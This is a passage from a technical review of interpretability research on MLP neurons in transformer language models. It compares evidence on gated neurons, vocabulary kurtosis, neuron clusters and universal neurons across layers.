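where f′ is the slope of f. When the gate is open, f(G) is positive and the first term points along r. When G is slightly negative, f(G) is a small negative number and the first term points along −r. A neuron whose weights suggest enrichment then removes what it detects. Oh and colleagues averaged this direction over text, with a correction for normalisation, and compared it with o.

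In the first layer of OLMo-1B, the two methods gave almost opposite results. Only 1 neuron in 200 had a negative cosine between r and o, but 199 in 200 worked, on average, against the direction they responded to. The disagreement grew during training. In the first quarter of the layers, the two methods gave the same sign for 80% of neurons after 4 billion tokens but for only 17% by the end of training, while the share of neurons with a negative average gate value rose from 18% to 84%.

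Two further results suggest that the gate causes the disagreement. When contributions from tokens with a negative gate reading were left out, the two signs agreed for 90–92% of neurons in every gated model tested. In plain models trained for the study, with 124 million parameters, the signs agreed for 99% of neurons, while gated models of about the same size, also trained for the study, developed the same early disagreement as OLMo-1B.

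Gating therefore explains much of the conflict. By the averaged measure, the strongest pairs in OLMo-1B oppose what they read in nearly every layer and reinforce it only in the last. This pattern is closer to that of the plain models than to the order the weights alone suggest.

The averaged measure also has a weakness, because it counts tokens on which the neuron does almost nothing. Take a neuron with G = −1 on 95% of tokens and G = 3 on the rest. Swish gives −0.27 and 2.86, so the average is 0.95 × (−0.27) + 0.05 × 2.86 = −0.11. If r and o point the same way, this neuron removes what it reads according to the average, but strengthens it whenever the neuron activates strongly. The average describes typical tokens, and the weights may describe strong activations better.

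However, small negative values sometimes matter. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that models rely on negative values in a small set of neurons for grammar.

In both kinds of model, a neuron's cosine tends to be lower the more often it is active. In GPT-2, nearly all of the most frequently active neurons have input and output weights that point in almost opposite directions. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between cos(r, o) and how often a neuron's gate is open. Activation frequency may therefore predict a neuron's cosine better than depth does, but comparing the two would require data on both from the same models.

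### Large weights and negative biases

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, whose probes found neurons shared between phrases in Pythia's early layers, also looked for superposition in the weights. Each Pythia neuron adds a constant b, called its bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs before applying the activation function. A negative bias acts as a threshold that can filter out interference between features.

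The pentagon described earlier shows why the bias and the size of the weights should change together. If both neighbours of an absent feature are present, the absent feature gets a false reading of 0.62. A bias of −0.62 removes it, but also reduces the reading of a present feature from 1 to 0.38. To restore that reading to 1, the network must multiply both the weights and the bias by 2.6. This makes the length of r 2.6 and the bias −1.6, for a product of about −4.2. Without interference, the length could be 1 and the bias 0, for a product of 0.

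In Pythia, this product was most strongly negative in the first quarter of the layers, which fits the probing results. But a neuron can need a negative bias without any superposition. If a neuron should activate on "social security" and each word adds 1 to its pre-activation, it needs a bias of about −1 so that neither word alone activates it. The negative product may therefore reflect early neurons combining tokens, whether or not they also represent features in superposition. The product is also of little use for comparing model families, because OLMo and many other gated models have no biases in their MLPs.

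### Scores over the vocabulary

The last measure considers what a neuron writes. A vocabulary projection compares o with the output vector of every token, giving one score z per token. High scores mark tokens that a positive activation makes more likely. If a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to the average, a person can often name what the neuron promotes. Kurtosis measures how extreme the scores are:

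kurtosis = average of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 50,000 tokens have normally distributed scores and ten of them are moved to 20 standard deviations above the mean, the kurtosis rises to 30. If the ten are moved to only 5 standard deviations above the mean, it rises to just 3.1, so a neuron that moderately promotes ten related words would be hard to detect by its kurtosis.

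Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues defined two kinds of neuron whose token scores have high kurtosis. Prediction neurons have a few very high scores, so they promote a small set of tokens, while suppression neurons have a few very low scores. Both kinds occur mostly in the last layers. Gerstner and Schütze found the same in OLMo-7B, where they used a very strict cut-off and counted 1,319 prediction and 410 suppression neurons, together 0.5% of the total. A looser cut-off would have given more, so these counts are a poor measure of how common such neurons are.

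In a gated model, the output weights alone can't separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons, because the activation can have either sign. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign from the cosine between g and r, but warned that the guess isn't very reliable. For example, this rule classifies the "again" neuron as a prediction neuron for "again", but the neuron subtracts "again" on most tokens.

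### Does high kurtosis mean one concept?

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) proposes high kurtosis as a sign that a neuron is monosemantic. To test this, the paper compares "concept vectors", the output weights of neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts, with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

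The test is partly circular because concept vectors are known for having a clear theme in their vocabulary projections, and a clear theme tends to go with high kurtosis. A stronger test would select monosemantic neurons by their activations and then check their kurtosis.

A neuron with low kurtosis can still have describable content. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, searches close to a neuron's weight vector for directions with high kurtosis. After finding one, it hides that direction's main tokens and searches again, 50 times per vector. A language model then describes each direction and writes some texts that fit the description and some that don't. The description passes if the neuron activates significantly more strongly on the texts that fit.

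In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of descriptions passed in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. In Gemma-2-2B-it, 46% passed in layer 4 and 47% in layer 18. Random descriptions passed 17% to 25% of the time. Gemma's early layer did about as well as its later one. The Llama results can't show whether the same is true in that model, because the team chose its layers for how well the residual stream matches the output vectors.

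### Why the vocabulary favours late layers

The model compares the residual stream with the output vectors only after the last layer. A late neuron has to write in directions this comparison can use, while an early neuron can write in any direction that a later layer reads. Vocabulary kurtosis should therefore be higher in later layers even if early neurons are just as easy to interpret. Avrahamy and colleagues found that kurtosis rose sharply early in the training of OLMo-2-7B and became concentrated in the middle and final layers. It is therefore a learned property, but it concerns how directly neurons affect the output.

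Oh and colleagues measured this direct effect in a 24-layer model they had trained. One neuron in twelve noticeably shifted the scores for the next token, and five out of six of those neurons were in the last quarter of the layers, which works out to about 28% of neurons in the last quarter and 2% in the rest. Most of the neurons without a noticeable direct effect wrote against the direction they read, and later layers read the change.

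Some early neurons can become readable when their weights are projected onto the input token vectors instead of the output ones. Gerstner and Schütze tried this on OLMo-7B, which has separate input and output vectors, and found "Egypt" in all three weight vectors of a layer 4 neuron that activates on "Egypt". They found similar neurons in the same layer for Thailand, Italy and Massachusetts. They picked these out informally, so the examples don't show how common such neurons are.

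The projection also misses some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, which write in directions that match no token. They change the length of the residual stream, and normalisation turns this into a change in the prediction's confidence. Gerstner and Schütze found two in OLMo-7B, both in the last layer and both conditional depletion neurons.

### Similar weights and similar concepts

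Cosines don't use the vocabulary, so they avoid the bias towards late layers, but they don't measure similarity of meaning. An orthogonal output neuron in layer 29 of OLMo-7B detects words such as "here" and "therein" and promotes "there". A person would call its input and output closely related, yet cos(r, o) is only 0.07. The 55% of neurons in this class may therefore include many that add information related to what they read.

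Superposition can also make two weight vectors similar when the features they serve are unrelated. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that weights describe one unit's effect on another in every context, but a polysemantic neuron contributes to different features in different contexts. A single cosine for such a neuron therefore combines its contributions to all of those features. This should matter most in the early layers if superposition is strongest there, as the Pythia results suggest. Those layers are also where closed gates make the cosine least reliable.

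## Groups of neurons that work together

If a neuron contributes to several unrelated features, each feature may be easier to find in a group of neurons than in a single one. Most researchers who look for such groups want to know whether they exist, and their evidence about which layers contain them is often a by-product. Some of it covers only a few layers, and some combines results from all layers.

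### Specialised neurons in T5

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues scored single neurons and then checked whether neurons with similar abilities belonged to the same groups. They studied T5 and Switch Transformer, a similar model in which every second MLP layer is a mixture of experts from the start of training. Both models have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, but the scores cover only the encoder.

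The team defined 576 "sub-functions", each a choice between two labels. Of these, 529 distinguish between two senses of a word, with 100 sentences for each sense. Another 39 concern factual knowledge, where the choice is whether a statement of a certain type is true. The remaining eight come from GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive.

They called a neuron's score on a sub-function its predictivity and computed it like this:

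1. Take the neuron's highest activation anywhere in each sentence.
2. Rank the sentences by that value.
3. Go down the ranking and, at each sentence with the "yes" label, note the share of sentences so far that have this label. The average of these shares is the score.
4. Repeat with the ranking reversed, and keep the higher score.

If there are three sentences of each kind and their ranking is yes, yes, no, yes, no, no, the shares are 1, 1 and ¾, which average to a score of 0.92. A neuron that doesn't distinguish the two kinds scores about 0.5.

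For each layer, Zhang and colleagues took the best neuron for every sub-function and averaged the scores by category. Task predictivity rose with depth, while predictivity for word senses and facts hardly changed. All three were well above the values in untrained models. The researchers suggest that the tasks suit the higher layers better because they are harder.

The curve for word senses may be flat simply because step 1 takes the maximum over the whole sentence. A neuron that detects the token "river" predicts the sense of "bank" quite well, even if it doesn't respond to "bank" at all. An early layer could therefore score as well as a later one without distinguishing any word senses.

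The best neuron's score also doesn't show how many others in the layer are nearly as good, and chance inflates it. The best of 3,000 useless neurons would score about 0.65 on 200 sentences, but only about 0.55 on the 2,000 sentences available for most tasks. The shapes of the three curves are therefore easier to compare than their heights.

### Do specialised neurons share a group?

Zhang and colleagues then divided each T5 layer into 16 experts with the MoEfication clustering described earlier, and used Switch Transformer's own experts as they were. They counted an expert as functional if it contained significantly more of the top 1% of neurons for a category than an even spread would give. These are the shares of functional experts:

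| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5 untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Switch Transformer, own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |

The evidence for real groups is much stronger for tasks than for word senses. Random groups do almost as well as the real ones for word senses. For tasks, the MoEfication groups do 17 times better than random groups (0.120 against 0.007), and the functional experts contain on average 3.3 times as many task neurons as an even spread would give. Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns, because the test adds up 529 sub-functions for word senses but only eight for tasks, and a small excess is easier to detect with more sub-functions.

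These shares combine all layers, and Zhang and colleagues don't break them down by layer. They do give a layer breakdown for a narrower question about Switch Transformer, which is whether distinctions between senses of similar words have their best neurons in the same experts. In the lowest mixture-of-experts layer, the rank correlation between word similarity and shared experts rose to about 0.6 during training and stayed there. In the higher layers it ended close to 0. In three of those layers it rose early in training, until the lowest layer's correlation first peaked, and then fell back to 0.

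So the low layers of this model seem to group neurons by word. The higher layers may group them by something more abstract, as the team guesses, but a correlation of 0 with word similarity is not evidence of that, because the correlation would also be 0 if the higher layers had no meaningful groups.

### Adding noise to whole groups

To test whether T5 uses the groups, the team added random noise to the activations of the experts with the highest task predictivity. This time they divided each layer into 96 experts to control the amount of noise more finely. Adding noise to 10% of the experts in the last four layers, about 3% of all experts in the encoder, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing.

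When more than 6% of neurons received noise, adding it to whole experts did more damage than adding it to the same number of individually top-ranked neurons. This was also true on five datasets that were not used to choose the experts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons in an expert work together. But they ranked the individual neurons by predictivity, and a neuron can predict a label without affecting the model's answer. The extra damage could therefore come from influential neurons in the experts that this ranking missed.

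The team added noise only to the last four layers because task predictivity is highest there, so the results don't show how the effect of noise varies with depth. Noise in the first four layers might have done just as much damage.

Switch Transformer was restricted to either functional experts or the other experts in its last four layers, then fine-tuned on 128 examples per task. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 74.5% with the functional experts, 72.8% with the others and 73.2% with no restriction. These gaps are small, since accuracy on a single task typically varied by one to four points between random seeds.

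### Groups settle before neurons

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 5,000. At each checkpoint they ranked the experts in a layer by predictivity for a sub-function, and did the same for the neurons. They computed the rank correlation between consecutive checkpoints. The correlation for experts reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the ranking of neurons didn't settle until about 75%. They concluded that a coarse modular structure forms first, before individual neurons settle into their functions.

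Averaging would be expected to produce some of this difference, because an expert's score is the mean over many neurons, so random changes in single neurons largely cancel out. The team therefore tried random groups of the same size, which settled more slowly than the experts. But random groups all have nearly the same average, so tiny changes can reorder them. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the grouping.

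A correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints also allows the ranking to drift a lot over many checkpoints. The period from 15% of training to the end spans 34 checkpoint intervals. If the correlation stayed at 0.9 and each change were independent of the last, the ranking at 15% would have a correlation of only 0.03 with the final one. The real correlations kept rising, so the drift was smaller than that. Showing that the structure is in place at 15% would require comparing that checkpoint directly with the last.

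The published curves are averages over all layers. They show that groups settle before neurons, but not whether early layers settle before late ones.

### The same clustering on a gated model

*Modularity in Transformers* applies MoEfication to a newer model, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, and finds a different pattern across layers. The team ranked neurons by the ratio of their activity on one type of text, such as legal opinions or biology, to their activity on text in general. (The printed formula inverts this ratio, presumably by mistake.) In each layer, they took the top 3.4% of neurons for each type of text and checked how unevenly these were distributed over the layer's 128 clusters.

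The measure is the area under a curve that plots the running total of selected neurons, with clusters sorted from most to fewest. The area is 0.5 if every cluster has the same number of selected neurons and 1 if a single cluster has them all. If 487 neurons were assigned at random to 128 clusters, the area would be about 0.64, because random assignment doesn't spread them evenly. This chance value is the same in every layer, so it can't explain why the measure changes with depth.

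The selected neurons were more concentrated in trained Mistral than in a randomly initialised copy, most strongly in the early and late layers. In T5, task predictivity rose with depth. These results are compatible because the T5 result measures how well the best neuron predicts a task, while the Mistral result measures how tightly the relevant neurons cluster. The tasks also differ, since T5's require a judgement about a sentence, while most of Mistral's are types of text that differ in vocabulary. Neurons tied to particular words could therefore produce the high concentration in Mistral's early and late layers without any grouping by task.

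MoEfication was built for ReLU models, but its clustering step can also be used to group neurons in Mistral, because it only needs their input weights. Zhang and colleagues list the reliance on ReLU as a limitation because it affects speed. The method saves computation by skipping neurons whose activation is exactly zero, which is rare for gated neurons like Mistral's.

The bigger problem is that the paper doesn't specify which of a gated neuron's two sets of input weights the team clustered. If it was the gate weights g, each cluster contains neurons whose gates tend to open together. If it was the other set, r, the clusters are partly arbitrary, because the sign of r is arbitrary and k-means would probably put r and −r in different clusters. Two neurons with the same function could then land in different clusters only because of their signs. If this happened more in the middle layers, it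 would weaken the clusters there.

The clusters match the selected neurons better in the trained model than in the random copy, so the method recovers some structure in gated models. However, the random copy uses only one seed, and the paper plots the results by layer without testing whether the dip in the middle layers is larger than chance variation.

More surprisingly, pairs of text types that shared many selected neurons in the trained model also tended to share many in the random copy. The team interprets this as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's random starting weights already contain useful subnetworks, which training then refines.

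But the random copy has different random weights from the ones Mistral started with, so its neurons have no connection to the trained ones. The two models only share the text they were given. PubMed abstracts and full papers use many of the same words, so they would activate many of the same neurons in almost any network. Similar texts therefore explain the similar overlaps better than structure that existed before training does. Overlap between two sets of neurons is weak evidence of a shared function unless it clearly exceeds the overlap in an untrained model.

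### Factorising activations layer by layer

Shafran and colleagues grouped neurons in selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small using matrix factorisation, which allows a neuron to belong to several groups. They factorised activations on 200 generated sentences about 20 concepts. In Llama and Gemma, they limited each group to the top 1% of a layer's neurons, or about 143 in Llama.

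GPT-4o-mini then described each group from the tokens on which it was strongest. The team generated five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't, and found the token in each sentence whose activations were most similar to the group. The detection score is the logarithm of the average similarity on fitting sentences divided by the average on the others. With 100 groups per layer, Llama's averages were as follows (the ratios assume natural logarithms):

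| Layer (of 0–31) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 2.99 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.48 |
| Equivalent ratio | 20 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 10 | 6.6 | 1.6 |

Scores varied a lot between groups, but with 100 groups the averages should be accurate to within about 0.2, so most of these differences are real. Three ways of starting the algorithm gave much the same profile, as did keeping 5% or 10% of the neurons. The dip at layer 12 is close to the one Choi and colleagues found at layer 11 when they scored descriptions of single neurons in the instruction-tuned version of this model. This part of Llama was therefore hard to describe with two quite different methods.

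They disagree about the last layer, where the groups scored worst but many single neurons had good descriptions. The detection test uses descriptions of the input, which can miss what a late group does, as they can for late single neurons. Choi and colleagues also tried many more times to describe each neuron.

Shafran and colleagues suggest that layer 0 scores highest because its activations have passed through less attention and so mix fewer concepts. This is plausible, but layer 0 may also score well because a group that responds to a single word can pass the test easily. One group in Llama responded to the word "resonate", and any generated sentence containing that word would activate it. An untrained first layer would also respond differently to different tokens, so it might score well too. They compared their groups with sparse autoencoders and a supervised method, but not with an untrained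 model or random groups, so the scores across layers have no null baseline.

In a second test, which measured steering, the team amplified each group while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The combined score, from 0 to 2, was 0.10 at layer 0, 0.27 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 16, 0.45 at layer 23 and 0.31 at layer 31. The first layer is best for detection but worst for steering. Its steering score is low because a change at layer 0 affects every later layer and makes the text less fluent, but the text still expressed the concept fairly often.

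Increasing the number of groups raised detection scores in most layers but lowered them in layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma model. The team suggests that this layer may contain fewer meaningful concepts than the number of groups they asked for. A fixed number of groups may therefore suit some layers better than others.

The clearest example is the days of the week. In GPT-2, the groups for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each group also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in Thursday's group raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the scores of most other days. A core neuron examined alone would look like a general "day" neuron, and only the combination of neurons would show which day was represented.

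### Following groups from one layer to the next

In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) investigated whether groups of neurons in one layer continue in the next. They first fine-tuned the MLPs in layers 7–14 of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B to score how well a passage matches a search query. They studied only these layers, which are roughly a fifth to two fifths of the way up the 32-layer models.

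Their better grouping method starts from the joint effect of two neurons. Let ℓ be the model's score for a passage, read off directly after the layer, and let ℓ₋ᵢ be the score after undoing the fine-tuning of neuron i. The affinity of neurons i and j is the average over passages of

φ(i, j) = −(ℓ₋ᵢⱼ − ℓ₋ᵢ − ℓ₋ⱼ + ℓ)

If the score is 10, and resetting either neuron alone lowers it to 9 while resetting both lowers it to 5, the affinity is −(5 − 9 − 9 + 10) = 3. Resetting both lowers the score by 3 more than the two separate drops combined. An algorithm from game theory then sorts the neurons into groups that are close to stable, meaning that few alternative groups would give all their members higher affinities.

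These groups had larger effects than those from ordinary clustering. For the relevance task in Llama, resetting one group lowered ranking quality by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for a group from hierarchical clustering and 0.02 for a random group. The advantage is unsurprising because the method selects for the joint effects that the test measures, but the test used queries from outside the training data.

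Chowdhury and colleagues tracked groups across layers by matching each group with one in the next layer, based on the strength of the weights between them. Between 47% and 78% of groups had no match and counted as vanished. Another 17% to 51% split, 1% to 12% persisted, and almost none merged. They infer that these layers mostly filter and refine features. They also describe vanishing as more common after layer 12, but the share of groups that vanished, averaged over the three models and three tasks, didn't clearly rise. It was 72% from layer 11 to 12, 65% from 12 to 13 and 72% from 13 to 14.

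There are good reasons to doubt these percentages:

- A group that counts as vanished in layer 9 may still affect layer 12 through the residual stream, as the team acknowledges.
- The tracking has no baseline. Random groups might vanish or persist at similar rates.
- The printed formula for the strength of a connection leaves out the output weights of the first layer. It uses the neuron's number to select a coordinate of the residual stream, but a Llama layer has 14,336 neurons and the stream has only 4,096 coordinates. The team must have computed something else.
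- Every percentage for Pythia is within one point of the average of the Llama and Mistral values. Separately trained models would hardly produce that by coincidence, so it is safer not to count Pythia as a third confirmation.

The evidence that fine-tuning creates groups of neurons with joint effects is much stronger than the evidence on what happens to those groups at the next layer.

### Modules that span layers

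Matching groups between layers is unnecessary if the groups can contain neurons from any layer. Yu and colleagues group all the neurons of a model at once, in the instruction-tuned 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Their method, ULCMOD, sorts neurons and text samples together into modules, each with a set of neurons and the samples on which they are most active. It starts from an ordinary clustering and reassigns one neuron or sample at a time, as long as this improves the objective.

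Rescaling the activations helps when comparing layers, because those with larger activations would otherwise dominate. The team also averages over all the tokens in a sample. This suits neurons that respond to a topic, such as mathematics or code, but a neuron that responds to a two-word phrase would barely show up in the average.

When ULCMOD grouped neurons in the 7B model into ten modules, each module's neurons were far more active on the samples assigned to that module than on other samples. But ULCMOD searches for this pattern, and the team checked for it in the same activations, so some of it would appear even in noise. Comparing ULCMOD with five other clustering methods shows that it is better at optimizing its own objective, but not how much of the pattern would arise by chance.

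Yu and colleagues describe a "clear function spatial arrangement" of the modules within the models. Their scores for comparing methods pool neurons from all layers, so they can't show whether the modules fit early or late layers better.

### Four domains in the same layers

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the largest in this group of studies. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Different networks in the human brain support these domains, and the team wanted to know whether language models are divided similarly.

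Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". A neuron's importance is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by a gradient that estimates how strongly its activation affects the choice between the answers. For each task, the team selected the most important 0.1% of neurons in the whole model, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets for different tasks.

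The Jaccard overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two tasks therefore shared about 23% of their top neurons if they were from the same domain, and about 6% if they weren't. Random sets of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.05%, so tasks from different domains still had 60 times the overlap expected by chance. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap appears mainly in the few most important neurons. When the selection grew to the top 5% of neurons, the overlaps were 14.1% and 10.2%.

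Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but each domain relied mostly on different neurons there. Only language also had many neurons in the early layers. Han and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which early layers process the language of the problem and later layers carry out the reasoning.

Much of this pattern could arise because importance was measured only at the last token of the prompt. In "132 − 129 =", the last token is "=" in both versions, so neurons at that position can't differ between them until attention has brought in information about the numbers. Before then, they score zero, even if early neurons at the position of "132" are essential. In several of the language tasks, the examples suggest that the prompt ends on the word that changes, as in "Grace noticed that" and "Grace noticed those", so the difference would be present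 from the first layer. Repeating the measurement at every token would show whether early layers matter in the reasoning tasks.

The finding that the domains use different neurons doesn't depend on this. When the team replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the alternative prompt, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in different domains. Language neurons were the most specific, with drops of 20.4 points within the domain and 0.5 points outside it. For social reasoning the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

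This kind of replacement pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so it exaggerates how much the model depends on the neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacement caused a drop of 32.9 points within formal reasoning, while setting the neurons to their average activation caused a drop of 8.0 points and preserved the contrast between domains. None of these interventions has results broken down by layer.

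Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels and found that the difference in overlap wasn't due to chance. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can't do most of the reasoning tasks, and found a separation between language and the rest but hardly any between the three kinds of reasoning. They conclude that the finer division depends on a model being able to do the tasks. But 0.1% of GPT-2 Small is only 37 neurons, and the model also differs from the others in size, age and type of neuron. An untrained copy of one of the six models would have been a useful additional baseline.

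Tasks in the same domain often have similar wording, and all seven of the team's own physics tasks share a template. The team controlled for prompt similarity in four ways, and the effect of domain was significant each time. The effect was 0.14 with the best measure of sentence meaning and 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three controls. Similar prompts therefore seem to account for much, but not all, of the overlap.

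### The profiles compared

| Study | Model | Grouping method | Null baseline | Depth profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | T5 and Switch Transformer encoders | Clustered input weights; built-in experts | Random groups; untrained models | Single neurons: tasks rise, word senses and facts flat. Functional experts: no layer breakdown |
| *Modularity in Transformers* | Mistral 7B | Clustered input weights | One untrained copy | Clusters match text types best in early and late layers |
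| Shafran and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 Small | Matrix factorisation | None for the profile | Llama detection: high at layers 0 and 18, low at 12 and 31. Steering: best at 23 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B | Stable groups by joint effect | Random groups, but not for tracking | Layers 7–14 only; most groups vanish or split |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | Joint grouping of neurons and samples | None; other clustering methods | Modules span layers; scores pool all layers |
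| Han and colleagues | Six models, 24B to 123B | Overlap of the most important neurons | Shuffled labels; GPT-2 Small | All domains middle to late; language also early |

The findings agree most about the early layers, where groups of neurons seem to correspond to words. The experts in Switch Transformer's lowest layers group similar words together, and the groups in Llama's first layer are the easiest to detect from text. The early peak in Mistral and the early language neurons in the six large models also fit this pattern, although each has another possible explanation.

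The findings differ in higher layers. Results for T5's task neurons and the large models' reasoning neurons both point to later layers, but both come from selecting neurons for labelled tasks. Methods that group neurons first and then look for a meaning find weak structure in the middle of Mistral and at layer 12 of Llama. At the end of the network, Mistral's clusters match text types well, while Llama's groups are hardest to detect.

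There is also some agreement that different functions can occupy different neurons in the same layer. Han and colleagues found this for their four domains. In T5 and Switch Transformer, the best neurons overlapped more for two sub-functions of the same kind than for two of different kinds, even within a single layer. A count of interpretable groups per layer would not show this division, because two layers can have the same number of groups whether those groups serve one function or several.

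## Neurons that recur in other models

Researchers can compare independently trained models to see which neurons they have in common. This requires neither labelled tasks nor clustering methods, both of which build a researcher's choices into the result.

Neuron 704 in one model has no built-in connection to neuron 704 in another. The models start from different random weights, and reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the layer computes. If a neuron in one model activates on the same tokens as a neuron in the other, the cause is probably something in the text that both models learned to track.

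*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives two reasons to expect neurons that recur across models to be monosemantic. First, in toy models of superposition, the features that reduce the loss most get their own neurons, and these features should be the same in models trained on the same text. Second, two models are unlikely to combine the same unrelated features in a neuron by chance. If each polysemantic neuron combines three features picked at random from 10,000, there are 167 billion possible combinations, so the chance that a given combination also appears in another model with 98,304 neurons is less than one in a million.

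Real models may not combine features at random, though. Features that never occur together don't interfere with each other, so if two models both tend to combine such features in one neuron, some polysemantic neurons could recur too.

### How matching works

Researchers run two models on the same text and compute the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other, across all layers. A neuron's nearest neighbour is the neuron in the other model that correlates with it most strongly.

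*Universal Neurons* classifies a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. To calculate this, the paper takes the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of four other models and averages the four values. It then repeats the calculation after randomly rotating each layer of those models, so that every "neuron" there is a mixture of the whole layer, and subtracts this baseline from the first average. For example, a neuron with an average of 0.8 is universal if its baseline is 0.2, but not if its baseline is 0.45, because mixtures of neurons then match it fairly well too.

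Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, instead keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour. They call the neurons in these mutual pairs Rosetta neurons. This rule can exclude duplicates that the threshold would keep. For example, if each model has five near-copies of a neuron for "the", all five can pass the threshold, but they might form only one mutual pair.

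Mutual matching also has no minimum correlation, so two neurons can form a pair just because neither has a better match. If all the correlations were independent noise, about half of the neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour, because each of the N² possible pairs would have a 1/(2N − 1) chance of being the best match for both neurons. Chance matches are far rarer in practice, probably because a few neurons are the nearest neighbour of a great many others and each can belong to only one pair. The chance level therefore has to be measured.

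Models from different families often split text into different tokens, so their activations don't line up. Dravid and colleagues keep only the token boundaries that fall at the same byte in both models, and average each neuron's activations between consecutive shared boundaries. Suppose one model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", and the other into "unh" and "appy". The boundaries inside the word differ, so the whole word becomes one unit, and a neuron with an activation of 4 on "un" and 0 on "happy" gets a value of 2. This averaging loses detail about neurons that respond to pieces of words. If these neurons are most common in early layers, matching between families will undercount early neurons.

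### Five copies of GPT-2

*Universal Neurons* used 100 million tokens of text to compare five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the reference model were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The team considered whether larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't fully explain the differences, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small.

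The share of neurons that count as universal, often quoted as 1–5%, depends on the threshold as much as on the models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied a similar measure to GPT-2 small three quarters of the way through training. They found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

Universal neurons have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer and activate less often. Their pre-activation values are usually negative but occasionally very high, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The pre-activation values of other neurons are roughly normally distributed.

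The team inspected many universal neurons and wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families:

| Family | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | One word, or part of a word | Mostly the first two |
| Position | A certain range of positions in the text | 0–2 |
| Previous token | The last token contained a comma | Most often 4–6 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No concentration |
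| Topic or context | Medical text, places in Japan | No layers given |
| Prediction and suppression | Raises or lowers the scores of years | Nearly all universal neurons in later layers |

The layers are mostly those of GPT-2 medium, which has 24, though the published examples of position neurons come from GPT-2 small. The team identified the last family, unlike the others, from the neurons' output weights rather than from the text that activates them.

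This order resembles the one found with probes and token tests, and it has the same weakness, because the tests detect tokens and grammar more easily than topics. There are also fewer features than universal neurons, because many of the neurons are near-duplicates. For example, 105 neurons respond to the beginning of a text.

A neuron's nearest neighbour in a model trained from another seed tended to be at a similar depth. This is good evidence that a neuron's depth isn't an accident of one training run. But it doesn't favour distinct stages over gradual build-up. If the residual stream changed only a little from layer to layer, a neuron's best match would still be at a similar depth, because distant layers would receive different input.

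Early layers contain some of the cleanest shared neurons, those for single tokens, but also many neurons that seem specific to one model. In GPT-2, the most frequently active neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the layers and have low excess correlation.

Nandan and colleagues checked whether universal neurons remain universal as training continues. More than 90% did in the last two of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and the rate was lowest in layers 2–5. This may mean that late neurons stabilize earlier in training. But a neuron with an excess correlation of 0.51, just above the threshold, can stop counting as universal after a tiny change, so a layer with many such neurons would also have a low rate.

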